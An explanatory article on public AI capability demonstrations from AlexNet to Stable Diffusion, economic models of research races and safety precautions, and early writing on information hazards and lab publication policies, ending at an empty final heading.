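# Public AI capability demonstrations and competition between developers before ChatGPT

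## What capability demonstrations are, and the main ones from 2012 to 2022

A capability demonstration is a public match, paper, demo or product preview in which a developer shows an artificial intelligence (AI) system doing something new. Some developers also release the system at the same time. The most widely watched demonstration was a match in Seoul in March 2016, in which AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, the strongest player of the previous decade, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) that the win came a decade earlier than many had predicted.

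In the ten years before ChatGPT, the organisations that develop advanced AI, usually called labs, produced a series of capability demonstrations. Labs may be companies, non-profits or state institutes. Commentators and some of the labs' own staff have said that the demonstrations had the side effect of prompting rivals and governments, who saw what had become possible, to invest money or build something similar. On this view, a demonstration shortens timelines, the field's word for estimates of how long it will take to reach some level of capability. It can also contribute to a race, in which each developer sets its pace by what it believes about the others, and this may reduce safety. The claim is easy to make in hindsight, because something always follows a famous result, whether or not the result caused it. Testing the claim requires care in establishing what a lab disclosed, to whom and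 when.

### How the systems work

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers that represent something (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence, the stones on a board), passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The multipliers in that arithmetic are called weights, and they are learned during training rather than written by hand. A procedure called backpropagation compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights layer by layer, from the last to the first (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Anyone who has the file of trained weights can run the model.

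Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It roughly indicates who could afford to repeat a result. Hsu reports that Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Graphics chips suit training because they carry out many multiplications at once. Most of the later systems needed more compute than a student could afford.

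Programs that play games usually learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the score as the signal. DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) combined this method with a neural network. The network takes the raw screen as input and estimates how many points will eventually follow from each possible joystick move. Training corrects those estimates using randomly chosen moments from stored past play. Earlier programs had mostly relied on screen features that engineers chose by hand, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls learning to act directly from pixels a major achievement.

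A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a large amount of text. GPT-2, by the San Francisco lab OpenAI, had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 8 million web pages. Web pages contain questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a network that predicts well enough begins to answer and summarise without being trained for those tasks. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that, in a test of supplying the missing last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 63 per cent right, against a previous record of 59. It was still far worse than specialised systems at translating and summarising. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion weights. The arithmetic per word grows roughly in step with the number of weights, so repeating the work took more than a hundred times as much computation, even before any increase in the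 amount of text.

### Four acts of disclosure

"Releasing" an AI system can mean showing a result, publishing the method, letting people use the system through an interface or giving away the model's weights, and each of these affects rival labs differently.

In AlphaGo's second big match, held from 23 to 27 May 2017 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, an improved version of the program beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in all three games. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) described the series as a closely watched measure of how far AI had come. DeepMind did not share the details of the improvements at the time. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) promised a paper on them later that year and meanwhile published fifty games that the program had played against itself. The match therefore gave outside engineers mainly an existence proof, which established that something could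 be done but not how to do it. Even this knowledge can redirect effort, a risk that some writers call an attention hazard.

DeepMind had already published the method behind the first version of AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a "policy network" that picks out promising moves and a "value network" that judges how good a position is. A search then looks ahead along the lines of play the two networks favour and ignores the many others. A competent team can work from this description, but it still needs its own engineers and computers, and some months of work. Hassabis and Silver hoped that other developers would "pick up the baton".

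OpenAI (2020) announced an application programming interface (API) for GPT-3 on 11 June 2020. Approved customers' software could send text to the model and get a continuation back, while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI chose this approach because it wanted the income and wanted to be able to cut off abusers, which it could not do after giving the model away. It also noted that few customers could afford to run models of that size themselves.

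In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) uses the title phrase for arrangements of this sort. A model is both a tool and information that people can copy and alter, and an interface lets them use the tool without giving them the information. Withholding only part of the information tends to fail. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online. Interfaces still reveal some information to competitors, since anyone with access can measure how good the model is. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that researchers used a testing toolkit from EleutherAI, an open research collective, to work out the sizes of the models behind OpenAI's API.

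On 22 August 2022, the start-up Stability AI put online the weights and code of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Recent consumer hardware could run it, as Open Future reported in *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. The package included a filter for unwanted images, which users could adjust, and a licence that made users responsible for lawful and ethical use. Neither gave the company a way to take the model back, and recipients could pass it on, as Shevlane notes of shared information in general.

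Labs sometimes use a staged release, in which they first publish smaller versions of a model or give access to a few users, and watch for harm before releasing it more widely. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 and published the largest version on 5 November 2019, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Stability AI also started with a limited group, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted access.

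Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sorts systems on a finer scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API-based, downloadable and fully open. The scale measures outsiders' access to a system but not how much its developer publishes about it, which also matters to competitors. DeepMind, for example, gave users no access to its language model Gopher, which Solaiman places at the closed end, but published a detailed paper that competing engineers could read.

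### The main showcases

The table lists the demonstrations that come up most often in arguments about racing between AI developers. The first column gives the date of each demonstration, and the last column gives any later disclosures.

| Date | System and developer | What the developer showed | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | AlexNet (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, University of Toronto) | Better recognition of photographs than any competing system on ImageNet, a very large image collection | Paper in autumn 2012; original source code in March 2025 |
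| December 2013 | Atari player (DeepMind) | One learning method for seven video games, working from screen pixels | Paper |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in Seoul | Method paper, in January 2016; no weights |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo, improved version (DeepMind) | 3–0 win over Ke Jie in Wuzhen | Fifty self-played games; method paper in October 2017; no weights |
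| June 2018 – April 2019 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Team play in the video game Dota 2; losses to professionals in August 2018, then a 2–0 win over the world champions on 13 April 2019 | A few days of public play online in April 2019; paper in December 2019; no weights |
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Coherent passages of text on almost any subject | Paper and smallest version at once; full weights on 5 November 2019 |
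| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | New language tasks from a few examples typed into the prompt | Paper; API from 11 June 2020; no weights |
| 30 November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | Protein shapes predicted close to laboratory accuracy in CASP14, a blind contest | Paper, code and weights in July 2021 |
| 5 January 2021 | DALL·E (OpenAI) | Pictures made from written captions | Selected samples; paper in February 2021; never the full model |
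| 6 April 2022 | DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | Sharper and more realistic pictures, and edits to existing ones | Paper; hosted access for invited users; API in November 2022; no weights |
| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, with researchers at Runway and LMU Munich) | Pictures from captions on a home computer | Code and weights, after an earlier release to researchers |

The order in which developers disclosed a method and its result varies from row to row, which matters when trying to identify what prompted later work. DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January 2016 and held the public match in March, so a team that began work on a Go program that April might have been responding to either. AlphaFold 2's result came more than seven months before the full method, and in the meantime imitators had little to go on beyond a conference outline and the knowledge that it could be done.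 GPT-3's paper and its API came two weeks apart, too close for timing alone to separate their effects.

The demonstrations also had different audiences. Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to computer-vision specialists at a conference in Florence, where the veterans were not convinced. Tens of millions of people in China watched AlphaGo's Seoul match online, and a hashtag about it drew 200 million page views on the Chinese network Sina Weibo, according to Google. DeepMind worked with the China Go Association and the Chinese government on the Wuzhen event. OpenAI aimed GPT-3 at software developers, and OpenAI (2020) counted tens of thousands of applications for the API by that September. AlphaGo is therefore the first case to check for an effect on governments, while any effect on engineers should appear after AlexNet or GPT-3, which the wider public barely noticed at the time.

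Developers also choose what a showcase includes. OpenAI said that it had selected GPT-2's published samples by hand, that getting a good one took a few tries, and that even on familiar topics only about half were reasonable. Solaiman mentions image releases that showed only animals or human silhouettes. A rival who judged a system by such samples could easily overrate it. Live matches leave less room for such selection. In Seoul, Lee Sedol publicly won the fourth game after AlphaGo answered his 78th move with a mistake.

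Solaiman finds that open release was most common until GPT-2, and that limited or closed release became more common afterwards, especially for powerful models from large companies. The number of new systems and the number of closed ones both rose sharply after 2021. The last rows of the table therefore cover a period when many systems were appearing, and a rival's product may have been well under way before the demonstration that seems to have prompted it.

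### Why ChatGPT marks the end

OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its language models, to the public on 30 November 2022. It soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). From then on, competitors had an ordinary commercial reason to hurry, because they feared losing customers to a popular product. That motive is very hard to separate from anything they learned about what AI could do. Money and press attention also rose so much that any single later event stands out less.

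Some demonstrations before ChatGPT also involved products. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, and Stability AI launched an image service, DreamStudio, alongside the free Stable Diffusion model, as PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) reported. But no earlier demonstration had put a product in front of as many people as quickly as ChatGPT did, and it is at least plausible that before December 2022 rivals were reacting mainly to evidence of what was possible.

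The questions are whether these events made rivals invest or imitate sooner than they otherwise would have, and whether labs acted on that possibility. The effect on timing is hard to establish, as AlexNet shows. In 2011 DanNet, a similar network that Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland had trained on graphics chips, won four image-recognition contests. Those contests used smaller collections of images, and by Hsu's account the wins did not change the field. Perhaps everything needed was already available, and somebody would have built a network like AlexNet within a year or two anyway. Or perhaps good results drew little attention until one came on the largest and most comprehensive test, in which case the demonstration itself made a difference. Both explanations fit the flood of neural-network papers after 2012. To choose between them, we would need to know what would have happened without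 the public result, which nobody can observe directly.

Labs' intentions are easier to document, because labs sometimes wrote down their reasons. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, it acknowledged that others could reproduce the model and argued that its release strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first. But the danger it named was misuse, such as fake news and spam, so its attempt to slow copying does not necessarily show that it feared a race between developers.

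## Formal models of how news of success changes rivals' effort

Long before AlphaGo, economists were modelling how one firm's success affects its rivals' research. A rival learns from a capability demonstration that the goal can be reached, which makes research more attractive (the feasibility effect), and that a competitor is ahead, which makes it less attractive (the discouragement effect). The rival speeds up if the feasibility effect is larger.

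Early models of research races contained only the discouragement effect because everyone in them knew the goal was achievable. Hussain recounts in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* that the follower in one such model gives up as soon as the leader is slightly ahead, and that in milder versions it slows down.

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption. Choi's firms do not know the hazard rate, which is the chance, in any short period, that a team still working on a problem solves it. They race through two stages, and each firm knows at once when the other has finished the first. The leader's success lowers the follower's chance of winning, but it also gives the follower a reason to think the problem is easier than it had feared. Choi expresses this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" The follower is ambivalent, and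 its response depends on the relative size of the two effects. Hussain describes the result more strongly, as a reversal in which the follower speeds up instead of dropping out.

### How far a success moves belief

The feasibility effect is larger the more doubtful the rival was. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, give a formula for a simple case with two firms, in which the problem is either solvable at a known rate H or not solvable at all. Both firms start with a belief α that it is solvable, and either would announce a success at once. After t years without an announcement, the belief has fallen to

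α·exp(−2Ht) / (α·exp(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

Suppose the firms start with even odds that a problem can be solved, and that a solvable problem would take each of them two years on average. After two years without an announced success, their belief that it can be solved will have fallen to about 12 per cent. An announced success then raises that belief to 100 per cent in a day, whereas the same success in the first week would have raised it from 50. AlphaGo's win was a roughly similar surprise to people who had expected it to take another decade. However, their doubt was about timing, and the formula covers only doubt about whether a problem can be solved at all.

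In these models, firms reduce their effort as they become less confident that a project can succeed. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that firms cut research spending as time passes without a success, and may leave the race. In Hussain's version, effort is proportional to belief, so a firm that gives the project a 30 per cent chance works at 30 per cent of the intensity it would choose if it were certain.

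Because firms act on what they believe, a false demonstration should change rivals' effort as much as a true one until people find out. Hussain gives the example of cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced energy from fusion at room temperature. They relied on a single, unverified experiment because they feared that a rival team would announce first. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the work, but most failed, and research tapered off.

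Drug development offers a rough check on the theory. *Rival Signals and Project Selection* examined how the top 15 pharmaceutical companies decided whether to move drugs from laboratory tests into human trials from 1999 to 2016. A company was less likely to go ahead when rivals had early-stage projects, and more likely when rivals had late-stage ones. The researchers interpret the early projects mainly as a sign of a crowded market and the late ones as a sign that the technology works. These are associations, and a drug in late trials is stronger evidence than a product preview, but both effects do seem to occur among real firms.

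### A worked entry decision

Suppose that a new kind of AI product is worth $1bn and that developing one costs $200m. A lab that cares only about the money should enter if

probability that the method works × expected share of the prize × $1bn > $200m.

A doubtful lab puts the probability that the method works at 0.3 and expects to win half of the $1bn prize if it does. Its expected return is 0.3 × 0.5 × $1bn = $150m, so it stays out. Then a competitor demonstrates a working system. The probability is now about 1, but the lab is behind and expects a smaller share. It enters if it still expects 30 per cent of the prize, which is a return of $300m, but stays out if it expects only 15 per cent, because its expected return is still $150m.

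A confident lab that already put the probability at 0.9 expected $450m and was investing anyway. It learns almost nothing about feasibility from the demonstration, but a good deal about its competitive position. If it now expects 30 per cent, it carries on. If it expects 15 per cent, it should stop, unless it has already spent much of the $200m. A rival's success can do little but discourage such a lab. A showcase therefore matters most to labs that doubted feasibility, in markets where coming second is still profitable.

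The effect on rivals also depends on the form of disclosure. A public match like the one in Wuzhen mainly changes the probability. A published method also lowers the cost of entry. If it cut that cost from $200m to $120m, the lab that expected a 15 per cent share would enter after all. Evidence of demand raises the prize. Competitors could learn something about the market as well as the technology from the rush of applications for the GPT-3 API. In a market worth $1.5bn, a 15 per cent share is worth $225m, which exceeds the original $200m cost of entry.

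The doubtful lab was also closer to entering than its odds of 0.3 suggest. It would have broken even at 0.4, and a few ordinary research papers might have raised its odds that far within a year or two. If so, the demonstration brought the investment forward by only a year or two. That would still shorten timelines, but by much less than a reader would infer from seeing a lab enter the field the month after a famous result.

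### When followers carry on and leaders keep quiet

The entry example treats investment as a single decision, whereas a lab can go on spending or stop at any time. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, study a two-stage contest whose organiser decides what the competitors hear about each other. (They call the feasibility effect the "encouragement effect" and the discouragement effect the "competition effect".) Once somebody finishes the first stage and the organiser announces it, nobody doubts that the project is feasible, and the question is whether the follower will carry on. Let c be the cost of a year's work, λ the yearly rate at which a competitor solves the first stage, μ the rate for the second stage and r the discount rate. The leader continues if the final prize is at least c/μ. The follower needs a prize of at least

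(c/μ) × (1 + (2μ + r)/λ).

With costs of $100m a year, a first stage that takes one year on average, a second that takes two, and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the leader needs a prize of at least $200m to continue, and the follower needs at least $420m. If the prize lies between those figures, the announcement leads the follower to drop out. Above $420m, both continue until one wins. A published method would shorten the follower's first stage. If catching up took three months instead of a year, the follower's threshold would drop to $255m.

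Public progress reports also have a drawback for the organiser. When competitors see one another's results immediately, a period without results makes them all pessimistic faster, and they quit earlier. Bimpikis and colleagues compare such a contest with one that discloses nothing until the end and costs the same in expectation. The open contest is less likely to produce the innovation, but it takes less time when it succeeds. By the same logic, if labs habitually announce their successes, a year without announcements should discourage all of them.

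Firms in Choi's model cannot hide a success, but in Song and Zhao's model they can choose whether to announce one. Announcing the first-stage solution brings an immediate reward, as a patent might, but also reveals the solution to the rival. In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms announce early successes, conceal later ones, and quit if they have not succeeded by a certain date. A firm that succeeds just before that date conceals the success because a rival that has not succeeded is about to quit, and an announcement would keep that rival in the race. At that moment, the gain from concealment is half the final prize multiplied by the probability that the rival has not yet succeeded. For a $1bn prize and a probability of 0.8, the gain is $400m.

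If real labs reason even roughly like this, the demonstrations on record are a biased sample, because they include only results that developers thought they would benefit from showing. But in Song and Zhao's model, disclosure reveals the full solution. DeepMind withheld the improved AlphaGo's method for months after the Wuzhen match, so it gave up less by demonstrating the system than the firms in the model would by disclosing.

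### Racing and safety

Research-race models deal with how hard competitors work, while another set, built with AI in mind, covers the precautions they give up to win. The best known of these AI models appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In their model, each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between zero and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards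 a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team can gain by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate how teams' knowledge affects what they would do at equilibrium, where no team would gain if it alone changed its precautions. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| What the teams know | What determines the winner's precautions | Risk at e = 1, μ = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
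|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | Enmity, μ and the number of teams | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | The winner's own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | The winner's lead over the runner-up | 42% | 42% |

The last row follows from a short calculation. Suppose the leader takes precautions s and its capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the most precaution the leader can take without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.25, the winner takes a quarter of the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent.

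When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. With a large μ, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous. With low enmity and a small μ, private knowledge is more dangerous, as in the right-hand column. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know, but their formulas support this without exception only for the step away from complete ignorance.

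The step from ignorance to some knowledge may be the relevant one. According to a 2013 assessment, AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route led to it. Every lab would learn something from a striking demonstration about its own prospects as well as the leader's.

However, the model fixes both the number of teams and their capabilities, so no team can respond to news by hiring people or buying computers, and no new team can enter. The result therefore concerns recklessness and has no direct bearing on timelines. The number of teams does affect the risk. With e = 1, μ = 2 and capabilities public, the risk is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. A demonstration that persuaded doubters to enter could therefore add danger even if existing competitors learned nothing new about one another.

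### Decisive races

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with a probability. Two states compete, each with a score k equal to capability minus precautions, and state i beats state j with probability

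exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 99 per cent at m = 50. Armstrong and colleagues in effect studied the case in which m is infinite.

Public knowledge of capabilities can lower risk by revealing that states are far apart, so they compete less, or raise it by revealing that they are nearly level, so both cut precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches 6. At lower values, public knowledge is safer, and as m approaches zero nobody takes any risk. Complete ignorance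 is at least as safe as private knowledge throughout.

The change occurs because cutting corners does little to improve a state's odds when chance plays a large part in the outcome. This is clearest to two states that know they are level, because their odds respond most to small differences in score. They restore their precautions quickly as m falls, while a state that knows only that it is weak keeps taking risks for longer.

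Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology builds on an existing one. If they are right, open demonstrations may reduce danger early in a technology's life and increase it later. A demonstration might itself increase decisiveness, since it can end the search for a workable approach. Their model does not include that possibility because it holds decisiveness fixed within each race.

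They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own caution and invests less in it. In a race with full enmity, where neither side knows its capability and precautions were already incomplete, giving winner and loser equal weight in overall safety halves the precautions both take. This matters if a demonstration attracts imitators who will never lead but can still have accidents.

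The working-paper version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' article uses the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as historical evidence. Before the launch, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority. He did after the launch, and the first American satellite went up in January 1958. The case fits the idea that a public success spurs a close rival. It also suggests a limit to the effect, since the United States must have done most of the work before Sputnik to launch a satellite within four months.

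The paper's missile example suggests the opposite. In the late 1950s American officials, encouraged by Soviet boasts, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An honest demonstration of Soviet capability might have slowed that race. Both cases were chosen to fit the paper's argument, and both concern how fast states built, whereas states in the model choose only how careful to be.

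In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that top AI labs regularly published capability results while still investing significantly in safety research, contrary to what *Racing to the Precipice* would predict. They give no spending figures for this. They caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### Beliefs that the models take as given

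None of these models supplies the probabilities that a real lab had in mind. In the entry example, the demonstration's effect depends on whether the rival's starting probability was 0.3 or 0.9, but in either case an outsider can see the same sequence, in which a competitor announces a result and the rival announces an investment some months later. Only documents and testimony can show whether DeepMind and Google doubted, before GPT-3, that larger language models would keep improving. The best clue is usually what a rival was doing before the demonstration, because a lab that already believed in the method would have had staff and computers working on it.

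## Written warnings before 2023 that publicity shortens timelines

Years before ChatGPT, some of the people who most feared advanced AI wrote about why they thought news of progress would speed up its development. Their texts are evidence of what labs and their critics believed, which the formal models take as given. They contain hardly any data on how rivals behaved, but most of the arguments depend on factual premises, and the writers disagree more about those premises than about the reasoning.

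### The attention hazard

The term "information hazard" comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. He defined it as a risk that comes from spreading true information. Many of his examples involve weapons. His draft of the paper dates from 2009, three years before AlexNet, so he was not reacting to any of the demonstrations.

Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for information whose specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details, because it may be all that a well-prepared developer lacks. He counts the mere demonstration that something, such as a nuclear bomb, is possible as an idea hazard. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to a potent idea that is already public.

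The attention hazard arises because a person who wants to do harm has countless ways to try and does not know which would work best. If defenders talk constantly about viral attacks, they show him where to look. A lab choosing a research programme has a similar problem, without any ill intent. In 2019 it could have spent its budget on larger language models, game-playing programs, robots or a new design. Papers on all of these were public, but a striking result in one area would have narrowed the choice.

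Bostrom set out to list the harms of information, expressly without weighing them against its benefits, and he recommended little. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the secrecy will guess that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

He came closest to giving advice when he discussed a country far ahead in military technology. If secrets leak faster as the country's lead grows, so that it can never stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead, introducing new generations faster doesn't extend the lead and only gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Applied to language models, this argument implies that a leading lab should neither show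 nor build its next system early. The argument depends on how fast secrets leak, which one could estimate from how long rivals take to match each result.

### A faster field or a closer race

Bostrom addressed AI directly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he issued as a technical report in 2016 and published in a journal in 2017. By openness he mostly meant promptly publishing algorithms, source code and scientific ideas. He thought that a single developer's decision to publish more would probably speed up AI, leaving less time for safety work. Safety work would also gain less than other AI research from extra openness, because safety researchers tend to share their results anyway. But he expected a little more openness to speed up the field only modestly.

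He worried more about the gap between first and second place. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computers and data, and more of them end up near the frontier. A leader that needs six months to build and test controls after its system works can take that time if it is two years ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, it would lose first place to a less careful developer. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will proceed without safeguards. The most careful of the early texts therefore gives only weak support to the claim that publicity shortens timelines, and much stronger support to the claim that publishing methods makes the race closer.

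A demonstration is a form of openness about capabilities, which Bostrom thought had mixed effects. He argued that it helps society plan, forecast risks more accurately and invest in solutions where they are most needed, and that it could show a government when to take over a project. But he also thought it could worsen the race, and cited the model he had built with Armstrong and Shulman. That model supports the point less than his note implies, since public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk in some of its cases.

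Anything a lab publishes long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness may do little harm. A project could start open and close later. But as Bostrom saw, a lab cannot use a policy it can reverse as a promise to share the eventual benefits, and the hope of sharing them was a main reason for favouring openness. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people both inside and outside the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and thought the widespread fear of concentrated power was justified.

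Musk's argument does not cover demonstrations, however. A lab that wins a public match without releasing its program gives nobody else any power, but it still shows competitors what is possible.

### The warning as policy

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future, while it put more weight on sharing research on safety, policy and standards. It did not explain in that clause how publication might cause harm, and it did not mention rivals. The concerns could equally have been about a race between developers or about misuse, which OpenAI feared from GPT-2 a year later.

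Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI feared that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also said that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to have any influence. The aims of avoiding a race and staying at the cutting edge conflict whenever the lab has an impressive result to show.

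The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment (making advanced AI do what its designers intend). In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI assumed that nobody can tell in advance whether an insight into alignment will also help people build more powerful systems. Soares offered two analogies for alignment research, interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment research resembled it, MIRI should publish as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central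 to discovering the methods that can. If alignment research resembled probability theory, publication might do harm, perhaps five or ten years later. MIRI could not tell which analogy held, so it chose to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

MIRI also had reasons for keeping its research private that were unrelated to rivals. Its researchers had found that they held back from ideas they might later regret sharing, and thought more freely in closed meetings. Writing for outsiders also took time. Soares acknowledged that privacy had substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and other people might waste effort rediscovering what it already knew.

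MIRI's policy was motivated by fear of the slow spread of theory, not by concern about public demonstrations. MIRI had no demonstration to hide, and Soares joked that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He thought the spread of theory mattered less if AGI was near, because others would have little time to build on the ideas. A famous demonstration should have its largest effect in the first months, so MIRI's reasoning applies to it only partly. MIRI left outreach to others in 2018, but had taken up policy and outreach itself by the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

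Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, published its internal policy on "infohazards" in July 2022. The policy was closer to the racing argument because it covered any information that might speed up AI capabilities. Such information could leak through staff, colleagues and friends as well as through papers, so Conjecture classified its projects as secret, private or public, according to who could know about them. A policy like this can keep a technique inside a company, but it has no effect on results that another lab has already demonstrated publicly.

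### Whether the danger in GPT-3 was the paper

OpenAI kept the GPT-3 model behind its API, partly as a precaution against abuse. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It reports the view that this precaution was misdirected, because the risky part of GPT-3 was the paper, which showed the benefits of scale.

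A spammer can do nothing with a paper about a model he cannot run, but a rival lab that reads it learns that it can spend money on larger models without waiting for a new theory. In Bostrom's terms, the paper was an idea hazard, and partly an attention hazard, since GPT-2 had already provided some evidence that size helped. OpenAI could withdraw a customer's access to the model, but it could not take back what the paper had revealed. Under the rules of AI conferences, as Shevlane describes them, nobody owns the knowledge in a published paper and its authors can demand only a citation.

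A competitor already confident that larger models would work would have learned little from the paper, and some evidence suggests that the leading labs already knew. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, cites this history to argue that such ideas do not depend much on any one announcement. But the engineers who understand a method seldom approve budgets of tens of millions of dollars, so a paper whose findings they already know can still be decisive for the people who do.

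In a widely read forum post in the summer of 2020, a writer asked whether AI was in an "overhang", meaning that developers already had the means to build something far more powerful but had not decided to. GPT-3 had been cheap by the standards of the largest technology companies, which could pay for much bigger models as soon as they thought it worthwhile. If AI was in an overhang, the post could itself have been a hazard, because it drew readers' attention to the opportunity.

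A reader raised this worry when one of the forum's moderators promoted the post. The moderator replied that many people in machine learning already held the view, so stating it again would change little, while open discussion would help people coordinate if the overhang was real. The moderator also argued that the post emphasized safety more than whatever might replace it would, and that it had already spread on a much larger technology forum, while promotion would mainly reach readers who cared about safety.

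The point about coordination is a good one, because labs can hardly agree to hold back from a step that nobody is willing to mention. The last point is less convincing, because everyone who passes on a dangerous idea, except the first person, can say that it is already public. Bostrom had warned against this inference in 2011, arguing that each further discussion makes an idea more salient. Neither side of the exchange had a measurement of how much one more mention adds.

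### The case for telling people

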